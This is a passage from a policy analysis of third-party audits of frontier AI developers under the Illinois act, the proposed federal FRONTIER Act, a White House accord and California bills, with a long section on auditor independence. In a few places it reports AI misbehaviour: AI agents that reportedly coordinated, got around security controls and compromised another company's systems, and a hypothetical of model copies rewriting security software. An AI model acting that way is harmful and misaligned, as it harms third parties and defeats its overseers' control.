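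However, the daily penalty does not clearly apply to a developer that rejects an IVO's recommendations, because the bill lists failing to respond to them as a punishable violation, but not declining to follow them. If a developer replied on time that it intended to do nothing, the IVO would call the response inadequate, the government would learn of that finding, and the public would read a redacted version. The bill calls for regulations on when corrective action is mandatory, so the Under Secretary, who has not yet been appointed, could close some or all of this gap.

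The bill has a separate procedure for the gravest cases. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who decides whether to suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. Disobeying an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

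IVOs face lighter consequences. The bill forbids them to make knowing misrepresentations but sets no fine, so the main sanction is loss of the license. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by its willful misconduct.

### The June draft

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much longer discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. The draft also covered education, layoffs, fraud, cybersecurity and research funding. Its audit provisions are easiest to follow in the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Obernolte's office.

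The draft would have required every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed IVO to check whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate. The July bill requires the adequacy review only for the few companies that have spent $10 billion on AI. It requires a compliance audit for a larger group, which may use unlicensed auditors. A company with $2 billion in revenue that had spent $3 billion on AI would have faced both checks under the draft but would face only the compliance audit under the bill.

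The frequency changed less. The draft provided for audits twice a year, and the July bill still requires an IVO to report at least every six months. The separate compliance audit is annual.

The draft gave the licensing job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body, and authorized $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. The July bill moves the job to the new Under Secretary. It is also stricter for the largest companies, because it shortens the normal deadline for reporting a serious incident from 15 days to 72 hours and adds the emergency orders, which do not appear in the summary of the draft.

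### What Congress could do to the Illinois audit

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, even without a conflict. Lawyers call this preemption. The two federal texts use it in different ways.

The June draft would have overridden any state or local law specifically aimed at the development of AI models, very probably including the Illinois audit requirement. The override would have ended three years after enactment, and Illinois could then have enforced its law again. The draft also exempted general laws, common-law remedies such as negligence suits, and rules on how people use AI.

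The FRONTIER Act's ban is narrower and permanent. No state could "adopt or enforce" a rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, or incident reporting. Lawyers could argue that "new" means new since the federal law, in which case an existing Illinois duty might survive. But the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, which leaves little doubt that the ban is meant to cover them.

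Depending on when the bill passed, there could be a gap between the end of Illinois's audits and the start of federal ones. The ban has no transition period, while large developers would have a year from enactment to hire their first federal auditor. If Congress passed the bill in June 2028, the Illinois audit requirement would end at once and no federal audit would be due before June 2029. The IVO reviews would start later still, because the Under Secretary must first write the rules and license an IVO. Early passage would largely avoid the problem, because the first Illinois audits are not due until 2028.

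Trahan's office defends the clause as proportionate, saying it "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies", leaving states free to protect minors, regulate the use of AI and set terms for their own purchases. The bill also gives states a part in enforcement. The Illinois Attorney General could opt in to receive reports and sue for the federal penalties of up to $1 million a day, though not while a federal suit over the same violation was under way. This is a good answer for someone who cares mainly about audits, because Illinois would exchange its own compliance audit for a close copy with better access for the auditor, and the biggest companies would also face an adequacy review.

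Opponents of preemption mostly argue that states should be able to act when Congress does not. StateScoop reported that Pritzker justified the Illinois act by saying the federal government was "unwilling to step in". The state attorneys general who wrote to Congress in September wanted a federal law that preserved their own powers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Newsweek that continued state leadership was "critical" (*California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz went further in *RTFB* (2026), where he reviewed two California bills and argued that it is no longer credible to call for a federal bill to handle the matter.

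A permanent ban makes this objection stronger, because states could not bring back their own audits if the Under Secretary licensed lenient IVOs or a later administration left the office empty. The three-year limit in the June draft would have addressed that worry better than anything in the July bill.

The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026, and nobody had formally introduced the June draft. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it has not passed when the next Congress begins on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

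### Six companies promise to hire auditors

Meanwhile the White House has obtained a promise of outside audits without any legislation. In September 2026 six companies signed an accord with the Trump administration: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It contained four commitments but no dates. The dates followed on December 3, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets them out. By December 31, 2026, each company is to:

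- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

If the companies keep to this, they will have auditors a year before the Illinois duty begins. That would give both the companies and the auditors useful practice, and a company that has gone through one audit will find it harder to argue that audits are unworkable. But the pledges are voluntary, so a company that broke one would not be fined, though it would face embarrassment and perhaps annoy the administration.

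The audit pledge also commits companies to little. A company can meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the pledge sets no date for finishing the audit. The published commitment does not name a standard for the auditor to apply, set qualifications for the auditor, guarantee access to evidence or promise that anyone outside the company will read the result. The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the internal standards they would presumably check, so a company may have to agree on the scope of the audit before it has finished writing those standards.

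Because it is voluntary, the accord could not stand in for the Illinois audit either.

### Evaluators inside the company

On December 7, the first day of California's new legislative session, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would take the choice of reviewer away from the developer. According to her office's outline, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would place "state-assigned embedded evaluators" in large frontier developers, defined as those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. One of the bill's sponsors is the Secure AI Project, the advocacy group that helped shape the Illinois act.

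An annual auditor reconstructs decisions from records after they are made, while an embedded evaluator can follow them as they are being made. This matters because the bill would also require developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally. The usual worry is that an embedded evaluator comes to see things as the company does. Assignment by the state removes the evaluator's fear of losing a client, but not the influence of daily contact with the people under review.

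Bauer-Kahan's office argues that SB 53's reliance on companies' reports has already proved inadequate. It is unclear whether any incident in the past year met the threshold for reporting to the government, including one in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A lawyer told Newsweek that hundreds of agents had coordinated, got around security controls and compromised another company's systems. Much of what the public knows about such cases comes from developers' voluntary disclosures. Bauer-Kahan's bill would widen the definition of a reportable incident and cut the reporting deadline to 24 hours, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

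As Mowshowitz reads it, AB 1 would also lower the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the present figure. The state's Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. The evaluators would have much more influence than an Illinois auditor, because the state could act on their findings without waiting for a lawsuit.

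A companion bill, State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, would require a narrower outside check. Developers would report every month how they divide their computing power among reducing risk, research and serving customers, and an independent party would verify the figures. Computing power can be measured, so verifying these figures would be easier than judging whether a safety framework is adequate.

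Either bill could conflict with legislation proposed in Congress. Newsweek notes that the June draft might conflict with California's proposals on testing and controlling AI development. The FRONTIER Act's ban would clearly cover the embedded evaluators and the monthly reports, which are forms of third-party verification and disclosure. Its effect on the state's power to suspend a model is less certain, because suspension is not among the three subjects it lists.

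The table sets these plans beside the Illinois act. "Revenue" and "spending" include affiliated companies where the text says so.

| Law or plan | Trigger | Auditor | Criterion | Frequency | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Model above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Third party hired by developer | Duties in the bill, including reasonable care | Annual | Up to 10% of computing cost, then 30%, if harm or imminent threat |
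| Illinois act (audits from 2028) | Over $500 million revenue in a year | Third party hired by developer | Section 10 of the act and own framework | Annual | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Over $500 million revenue in a year | IVO licensed by CAISI | Compliance and adequacy | Twice a year | Up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in three years | Third party hired by developer | Own framework | Annual | Up to $1 million a day |
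| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in three years | IVO licensed by Under Secretary | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Ongoing, with reports at least every six months | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| ASSURE Act (introduced December 2026) | Over $100 million a year on frontier research and development | Evaluators assigned by the state | Catastrophic risk before internal use and release | Ongoing | State may suspend a model |
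| White House accord | Signature by the company | External auditor hired by company | Not defined | Not defined | None |

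## What developers are audited against

An auditor has to decide what counts as passing before looking at the evidence. Suppose a company promises "robust" safeguards, and the auditor asks what that means only after learning that testers got past them in 4% of attempts. The company might say that anything under 5% is robust, a critic might insist on 1%, and nobody could show that either was wrong. If the auditor and the company had agreed on a figure beforehand, the auditor would only have to compare the test result with it. Staff would also know which records to keep, and readers could compare one year's audit with the next.

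The company can know which subjects an audit will cover, but it shouldn't see the exact test questions in advance. If it knew the questions in a test of biological knowledge, it could train its model to refuse those and few others. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against such gaming, and to be free to define their own measures instead of checking only the ones a company has picked.

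### Where the criteria come from

The Illinois act itself sets some criteria. Developers must review their frameworks every year and publish each material change within 30 days, which an auditor can check mostly by comparing dates. The company's own framework sets most of the substantive criteria, such as which tests to run and what to do about a bad result.

Technical standards mostly become audit criteria in the same way. The Illinois General Assembly requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, but it names none. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's approach as "informed by" ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, and by a voluntary risk framework from the US standards agency NIST. That claim is so loose that an auditor could hardly find a breach. The framework also lists ISO 27001 certification, which an auditor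 can confirm by asking for the certificate.

The act's list of topics includes models that a company uses "extensively" internally and the "adequacy" of mitigations. The auditor has to judge what those words mean in each case.

It is not always obvious which company document the auditor should use. Anthropic (2026) describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary and says it handles statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets legal requirements, but said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The Illinois audit concerns the framework that a developer publishes to comply with the act. A promise that appears only in a voluntary policy might therefore fall outside the audit, although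 the act's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk would still cover what the company says about it.

### Easy promises

The main objection to auditing a company against its own framework is that the company can easily pass if the framework is vague or weak. OpenAI's document contains both firm and soft promises. The company "will complete" an assessment of the framework at least once every 12 months, which an auditor can check. It also "may solicit" input from outside experts, so it could comply without consulting any. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection, but it doesn't say how much risk is acceptable.

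*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the risk-management group SaferAI, measured how common such wording is. It scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best-scoring framework on every criterion would have reached 54%, so much of the shortfall came from omitting practices that at least one company had already written down.

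On external audit, the Emirati company G42 scored 90% for promising annual outside audits of its compliance. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. Anthropic scored 75% for a roughly annual outside review limited to procedure. OpenAI scored 50% because it promised outside checks of its security and safeguards, but not of whether it followed its framework. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each scored 10%. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference or suppression.

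Stelling and colleagues based these percentages on what companies had written, not on how safe the companies were. A company with careful staff and a thin document would score low, and one that set its danger thresholds far too high could still score well for having thresholds at all. Scorers could disagree about whether a passage deserved 25% or 50%. But the wording matters a great deal in a compliance audit, because the auditor can only hold a company to what it wrote. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

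Companies can also soften their promises. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's 2025 framework and found that by August xAI had dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of AI substantially accelerating AI research, but the next version referred only to "historical rates". Either change would make a compliance audit easier to pass without making any model safer.

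### How the frameworks have changed since

The scores are already out of date for Anthropic, which came first. Stelling and colleagues assessed a May 2025 version of its policy. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July 8, so an auditor examining the first seven months of 2026 would have had to work with six versions.

In the rewrite, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it could not make its models safe enough. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. It now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also took on new reporting duties, including a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It must share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees, who could object if the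 public version hid something important. A separate roadmap sets out safety goals that Anthropic describes as public goals rather than hard commitments, so an auditor could check only whether the company reported its progress.

The new policy has more deadlines and named documents than the old one, which makes it easier to audit, but it restricts the company less. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research center GovAI, defends part of this change, arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place commitments it won't follow. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

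### What a compliance audit can still do

An auditor can check compliance without settling open scientific questions. Nobody yet knows exactly which test results show that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, but an auditor can establish that a company ran the test it promised, that the result crossed the company's threshold, and that managers released the model anyway. In Illinois, that would violate the law.

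The audit can also expose vague wording. Homewood and colleagues suggest requiring reviewers to list every commitment that needs a more precise definition. A report with "cannot determine" beside 15 promises would be embarrassing, and might push a company to improve its framework. They also recommend replacing optional clauses with conditional ones. For example, a company could name the test result that would oblige it to consult experts, instead of saying that it may consult them.

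Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to assess a framework. The reviewer can grade each promise as written, which is cheap but leaves much to interpretation. The company can translate its promises into controls, which are specific procedures that a reviewer can confirm exist. For example, if the company promises to keep a model's safety case (the written argument that the model is safe enough) accurate after release, the controls might include having two named staff members monitor it and reviewing likely threats every quarter. Or the reviewer can grade how mature each process is, on a scale from improvised to continuously improving. Controls probably suit a legal audit best, since finance and technology companies already use them widely, but they cost more to design and can become too rigid when the risks change.

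Anthropic's October 2024 review of its first year under the policy shows what a compliance check can find and how a company may respond. Anthropic reported several shortfalls. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It had also run some tests without basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, which can reveal abilities that a plain question misses. The second lapse matters far more for safety, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic judged the risk from all the lapses minimal. It extended the interval to six months, saying that rushed tests were of lower quality. That may well have been a good decision, but it meant the same delay would no longer be a breach.

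### The missing standard of acceptable risk

Supporters of adequacy reviews want someone outside the company to judge whether the thresholds, tests and safeguards are good enough. Their case is strongest where frameworks contain the least detail, as with loss of control, meaning a model that acts against its developer's wishes. Stelling and colleagues gave measures against it a median score of 6%, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do. A compliance auditor would find little to check, yet some researchers consider this danger among the most severe.

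A reviewer judging adequacy, however, needs to know how much risk is too much. A company could state its tolerance as a probability and a size of harm, for example less than a 1% chance per year of causing over $500 million in damage. None of the 12 companies had done so. OpenAI had defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but had not said what probability of such harm it would accept. The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk likewise sets a size of harm but no probability.

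Suppose two reviewers both estimate a 0.5% annual chance of such damage. Under the 1% rule, both would approve the model. Without a rule, one might approve it and the other reject it, although they agree on every fact. More research on testing would not resolve that disagreement.

Competition also makes it harder to set a standard for acceptable risk. Several companies judge their risk partly by what rivals have already released, reasoning that one more dangerous model adds little to the total. If every company reasons this way, safety standards can fall across the industry, but a company that refuses to may lose business without making the world much safer. An auditor has no special authority to choose between these positions, so a legislature or regulator would have to. The federal FRONTIER Act attempts this by having licensed reviewers weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic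 risk.

Anthropic recommends that, in the long run, third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. It also warns that actors may differ greatly on what good risk assessment is. For now, the annual review it promises covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Its policy separately provides for outside experts to critique its risk reports, which is closer to a review of adequacy, but requires this only in certain cases.

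### Borrowing from accountants

The Illinois act invokes "generally accepted auditing standards", which in American finance are the rules for auditing financial statements. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants writes them for audits of private companies, and a separate board, the PCAOB, sets the standards for audits of listed companies. These standards cover how auditors plan their work, gather and record evidence, remain skeptical and report their opinion. A separate set of rules that American companies follow, generally accepted accounting principles, defines what correct accounts look like.

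AI auditors can borrow existing rules on how to audit, but they have no equivalent of the accounting principles that company accounts are judged against. The rules that fit best are probably the standards accountants use for subjects other than financial statements. The main international one is ISAE 3000, from the IAASB, and the American Institute of CPAs has similar standards that cover compliance with laws and contracts. An accounting firm could follow either to plan an AI audit, choose samples and decide whether it had enough evidence, but both depend on suitable criteria already existing.

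ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, provides some criteria for how an organization manages AI. To be certified, an organization must assign responsibilities, assess risks, carry out internal audits and correct problems. The standard is meant for any organization that develops or uses AI, including a hospital that buys a scheduling tool, and it sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. A frontier developer could meet it and still do a poor job of testing whether its models could help someone make biological weapons. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organizations against ISO/IEC 42001, including how competent their staff must be. It could help a state decide what to expect of AI auditors, but it adds no criteria for the safety of frontier models.

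Work aimed at frontier developers is at an earlier stage. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an auditor relied on the company's word. They recommend the first level, roughly the best of current practice, for frontier AI generally. The second, with deeper access and a wider look at the company, is their near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Because the levels describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, they would not settle what the company must do to pass. As late as July, Anthropic wrote that there were "no well-established organizations or procedures" for outside review of its risk reports.

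"Substantially complied" is also an awkward standard to audit against. The nearest accounting phrase is "in all material respects", and accountants treat an error as material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the people relying on the report. For financial statements, they often start from a number, such as 5% of pre-tax profit, then consider the nature of the error, since even a small bribe may matter. An AI auditor has no common unit for adding up a late document and a missing weapons test. The sensible question is whether the lapse would change a reasonable reader's view of how well the company controls catastrophic risk. A document that is three days late usually would not, but skipping the only biological test probably would, even if the company ran 50 other tests.

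Accountants have two further options that the act does not mention. If a serious problem is confined to one part of the accounts, they can approve the accounts "except for" that part. If they cannot get enough evidence, they can decline to give an opinion. An Illinois auditor could use both options, and would need to decline to give an opinion on some of the promises that companies now make.

### One clause, three results

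In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of "determining" that a model it uses only internally could pose risks that "significantly exceed" those it has already analyzed in public. The risks are high-stakes misalignment (roughly, a model sabotaging important work) and the automation of research. An Illinois auditor would test this promise only if Anthropic included it in the framework it published under the act, but it is a good example of the wording auditors will encounter.

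The auditor might turn it into this criterion: for every model in internal use during the year, the company made a dated decision on whether the clause applied and, if it did, published an analysis no more than 30 days later. The dated decision is the auditor's addition. Without one, nobody could tell when the 30 days began. The auditor would then ask for:

- a list of all models in internal use, with the dates when staff began using them;
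- test results for each model, and for the earlier models whose risks Anthropic had already analyzed publicly;
- minutes, messages or forms that show who made each decision and why;
- logs of what the models were doing inside the company;
- the published analyses and their dates.

The auditor would also want to interview some of the researchers who used the models and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, to find out whether anyone raised the question before it appears in the records.

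If the officer signs a decision on March 3 that a new model meets the test, and the company publishes its analysis 25 days later, on March 28, the company passes. If it publishes on April 20 instead, it is 18 days late and has deviated from its policy. Whether the deviation is material depends partly on what happened during the delay. It would be hard to call the delay immaterial if thousands of copies of the model were rewriting the company's security software during that time.

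Now suppose that the model scores much higher than its predecessor and two researchers write that the company should publish something, but nobody ever makes a decision. The 30 days never start, because they run from the company's own determination. The auditor can report the lack of a procedure as a weakness in internal controls, but can't easily say that Anthropic broke its promise, since the policy gives no figure for "significantly". However, in a neighboring clause that uses almost the same test, Anthropic says the category will at least include any model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If the logs showed such use, the auditor would have good grounds to call the failure to publish a deviation. Otherwise, the auditor cannot tell whether Anthropic deviated from its policy, and should say so.

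A company can avoid some of these dead ends by acting once it can no longer rule out a danger, without waiting for proof. OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. An auditor would only need to check when OpenAI reached that conclusion, what its framework required from then on, and whether staff did it, without establishing what Astra could do.

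## Who may act as an independent auditor

An auditor in Illinois needs no license, and no official has to approve the developer's choice, so the value of the first audits will depend heavily on whom the developers hire. A good auditor must have the expertise to recognize problems and be willing to report them. There must also be enough good auditors for every covered company to hire one.

### How a paying client sways an auditor

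Almost all financial audits follow the auditee-pays model, in which the audited company chooses its auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. This can bias an audit even if no one offers a bribe. Suppose a small firm earns $2 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the client for another five years. It then discovers that the developer skipped a test it had promised to run. If calling the lapse material raises the chance of losing the client by 25 percentage points, the expected cost is a quarter of the $10 million in future fees, or $2.5 million. The firm can avoid that cost by deciding that the lapse was minor, and it might sincerely believe so, since the Illinois act doesn't define "material".

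Small auditors probably feel this pressure most, as Homewood and colleagues note, because one large client provides a larger share of their revenue. Most auditors that specialize in frontier AI are small.

Letting developers choose their auditors can bias results even if no auditor lowers its standards to please a client. If firms apply different standards in good faith, developers will tend to hire the more lenient ones, which then gain the most experience and become the obvious candidates for later contracts.

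Auditors do have a reason to be strict, because a company gains little from the signature of a firm nobody trusts. But an auditor's reputation suffers only if people find out about its bad audits. False financial accounts usually come to light eventually, when the company runs out of money. An AI developer, however, could go for years with weak safeguards against the use of its models in biological attacks without anyone attempting one, and during that time its careless auditor would seem as good as a careful one.

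Evaluators who refuse a developer's money still need early access to its new models, and Brundage and colleagues warn that they may soften their findings to keep it. Developers can also bargain over what evaluators publish. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, Reuters reported in October 2026 that both companies had sought control over what evaluators published. Anthropic acknowledged that it approved reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information. A legal duty to be audited weakens this leverage somewhat, because a developer can turn away one auditor but not all of them.

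### The remedies and their costs

A ban on financial interests prevents auditors from profiting when the client's value rises. An accounting firm can comply easily, but many of the people who know frontier models best own shares in the companies that built them, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the client but let other team members work on the audit if they disclose their shares.

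A ban on results-based fees imposes almost no burden. It rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the firm in the example above could still lose $2.5 million.

Lawmakers can also forbid auditors to sell other services to the client. A firm that earns $1 million from auditing a company and $10 million from advising it could lose much more than the audit fee if it displeases the client, and may end up checking its own advice. But under such a ban, the organizations best able to test models might have to choose between testing for a developer and auditing it.

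A related rule limits how much of an auditor's revenue may come from one client. Brundage and colleagues mention benchmarks of 10% or 15% from other fields, but doubt they would suit such a small industry. A specialist that audited only frontier developers and charged them all the same fee would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%. If there are about a dozen covered developers, only one such specialist could exist. Large accounting firms would meet the limit easily, so the rule would favor them.

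Rotation rules require a change of audit firm or lead audit partner after a fixed period. Listed American companies must change the lead partner after five years, and EU rules for large online platforms limit an audit firm to ten consecutive years. A new auditor may notice problems that the previous one had stopped questioning, and an auditor who must leave has less future income to protect. But each new auditor has to learn how the company works and be given access to its confidential information. Rotation also does little to protect auditors from the threat of early dismissal unless they have a guaranteed term.

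A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between an auditor and a developer it audits. An auditor who hopes for a job at the developer has reason to go easy on it, and a former employee may be judging the work of friends. But the field is small, so a long wait would exclude many qualified people. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions, though they acknowledge that the lead auditor could become a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work.

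Having a regulator or another third party assign auditors does the most to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. But whoever assigns them has to match auditors to companies competently and without political favoritism, and a bad match is harder for either side to leave.

Developers could pay a levy into a common fund that pays the auditors, which would remove the developers' control over the fee. A levy of 0.05% of revenue would raise $15 million a year from a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue, probably enough for a substantial audit. The fund's administrator would have to decide how much work each audit needs, and a fixed fee could tempt auditors to do as little as possible. Insurers could pay the auditors instead, and they would want accurate audits because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. They lack that incentive for any catastrophe their policies exclude,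 and some insurers have asked regulators to allow exclusions for AI.

In a random re-check, a second auditor repeats part of the work. Even a small chance of a re-check could make a careless auditor more careful, but re-checks expose sensitive material to more people. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers assigned pollution auditors at random, paid them centrally and re-checked some of their work, and the auditors' reports became much more truthful.

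Finally, the law can make auditors liable for careless work. But a firm with $10 million in revenue could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster. Brundage and colleagues fear that liability would lead auditors to refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where outside checks matter most. They favor limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as it doesn't free both the developer and the auditor from liability for the same harm. A milder measure is to make the lead auditor sign the report personally, which they say has improved financial audits.

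The table compares the Illinois act with the two kinds of review in the federal FRONTIER Act.

| Remedy | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act review by an IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on financial interests | Yes | Yes | Independence from the AI industry required for a license |
| Ban on results-based pay | Yes | Yes | Left to regulations |
| Conflicts of individual staff | Disclosed | Disclosed | Lead official certifies that the IVO has none |
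| Signature of lead auditor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on other services | No | No | Left to regulations |
| Rotation | No | No | No express rule |
| Cooling-off period | No | No | Left to regulations |
| Assignment by a third party | No | No | No, developer chooses among licensed IVOs |
| Payment from a common fund | No | No | No |
| Re-checks | No | No | Officials may order them |
| Auditor liability | No penalty in the act | No penalty in the bill | Loss of license, but near-immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes |

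The Illinois audit and its federal copy rely on the cheapest remedies, which leave the client free to choose and replace its auditor.

The IVO system is stricter in some ways. The U.S. House bill would require IVOs to report their funding sources and check the independence of their own staff and leaders. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment to reproduce an earlier finding, though the bill doesn't require these re-checks to be random or regular. The bill is more lenient on liability. Victims would need "clear and convincing evidence" of willful misconduct, and an IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of it.

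The bill doesn't define independence from the AI industry. An IVO could earn most of its income from the developers it assesses, which would make it hard to call independent, but the bill offers no other source of funding.

### The candidates

The Big Four accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, know the most about auditing. They check whether organizations follow rules, handle confidential information for banks and defense clients, and in 2017 audited every company in the S&P 500 index. Homewood and colleagues rate the firms' expertise in frontier AI as low and suspect the market may be too small to interest them. The firms also have extensive business ties to AI developers. In 2024 PwC agreed to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT to other businesses, and in 2025 Deloitte announced that it would provide Anthropic's Claude to its staff worldwide. A resale agreement might count as a financial interest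 under the Illinois act, but being a customer probably would not.

Testing companies have long experience of judging other companies' products. The best known in America is UL Solutions, which began in 1894 as a Chicago laboratory for testing electrical equipment. It has a reputation to protect, and its thousands of clients mean that no AI developer would dominate its income. But AI developers change their models constantly, which makes them harder to test than appliances, and much of an AI audit concerns the company's decisions. Booz Allen, a defense and technology contractor, also evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI says in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that many existing evaluations look only at performance and omit, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities.

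Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research understand the models best. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named both, along with Pattern Labs, as outside testers of its o3 model. But Homewood and colleagues found in 2025 that such evaluators had no experience of compliance reviews and limited capacity to do them.

METR says it accepts no funding from frontier developers, but it has personal ties to them. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics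 also point to some evaluators' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI.

These ties deserve disclosure, but they don't show that METR's work is biased, and METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's risk reports. The Illinois act would not disqualify an audit firm because of a marriage like this one, but the audit report would have to disclose any conflict of interest the marriage created for a member of the audit team.

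*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the act forbids audits by evaluators that have research relationships with developers. That overstates the ban, which covers financial interests. An unpaid research partnership is not clearly a financial interest, and even a paid testing contract may not be one.

Security firms such as NCC Group and Mandiant can judge whether a thief could steal a model's weights, and they are used to handling sensitive information. They know less about biological risks and how a company decides to release a model. Mandiant could hardly audit Google, which owns it, and Google also owns part of Anthropic.

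Smaller AI audit firms, such as BABL AI and Holistic AI, already check compliance with AI rules, mostly for companies that use AI in products or hiring. Homewood and colleagues doubt that these firms' security is good enough for auditing a frontier developer. Law firms are good at interviewing witnesses and tracing events through documents, but they usually lack technical knowledge. They are also used to keeping clients' secrets, which can conflict with producing a report the client must publish.

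The most prominent of the new bodies is AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, is the lead author of its main proposal for frontier audits. AVERI has so far mainly worked on how others should conduct audits. In December 2025, it founded the AI Evaluator Forum with METR, the research organization RAND, and five other groups. Evaluators who follow the forum's first standard, AEF-1, disclose any financial dependence on the companies they assess.

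No candidate has every skill, so the most likely arrangement is a team. An accounting firm could lead and sign the audit, and subcontract the technical questions to an evaluator. Homewood and colleagues recommend a Big Four firm with an evaluator for companies that want more than a minimal review. The Illinois act allows this arrangement because auditors can meet its competence test through experience of contracting with frontier safety experts. But sharing the work can make it unclear who is responsible. The FRONTIER Act addresses this for IVOs by holding the lead organization fully responsible and applying the same conflict-of-interest rules to its subcontractors.

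### Whom the companies have hired so far

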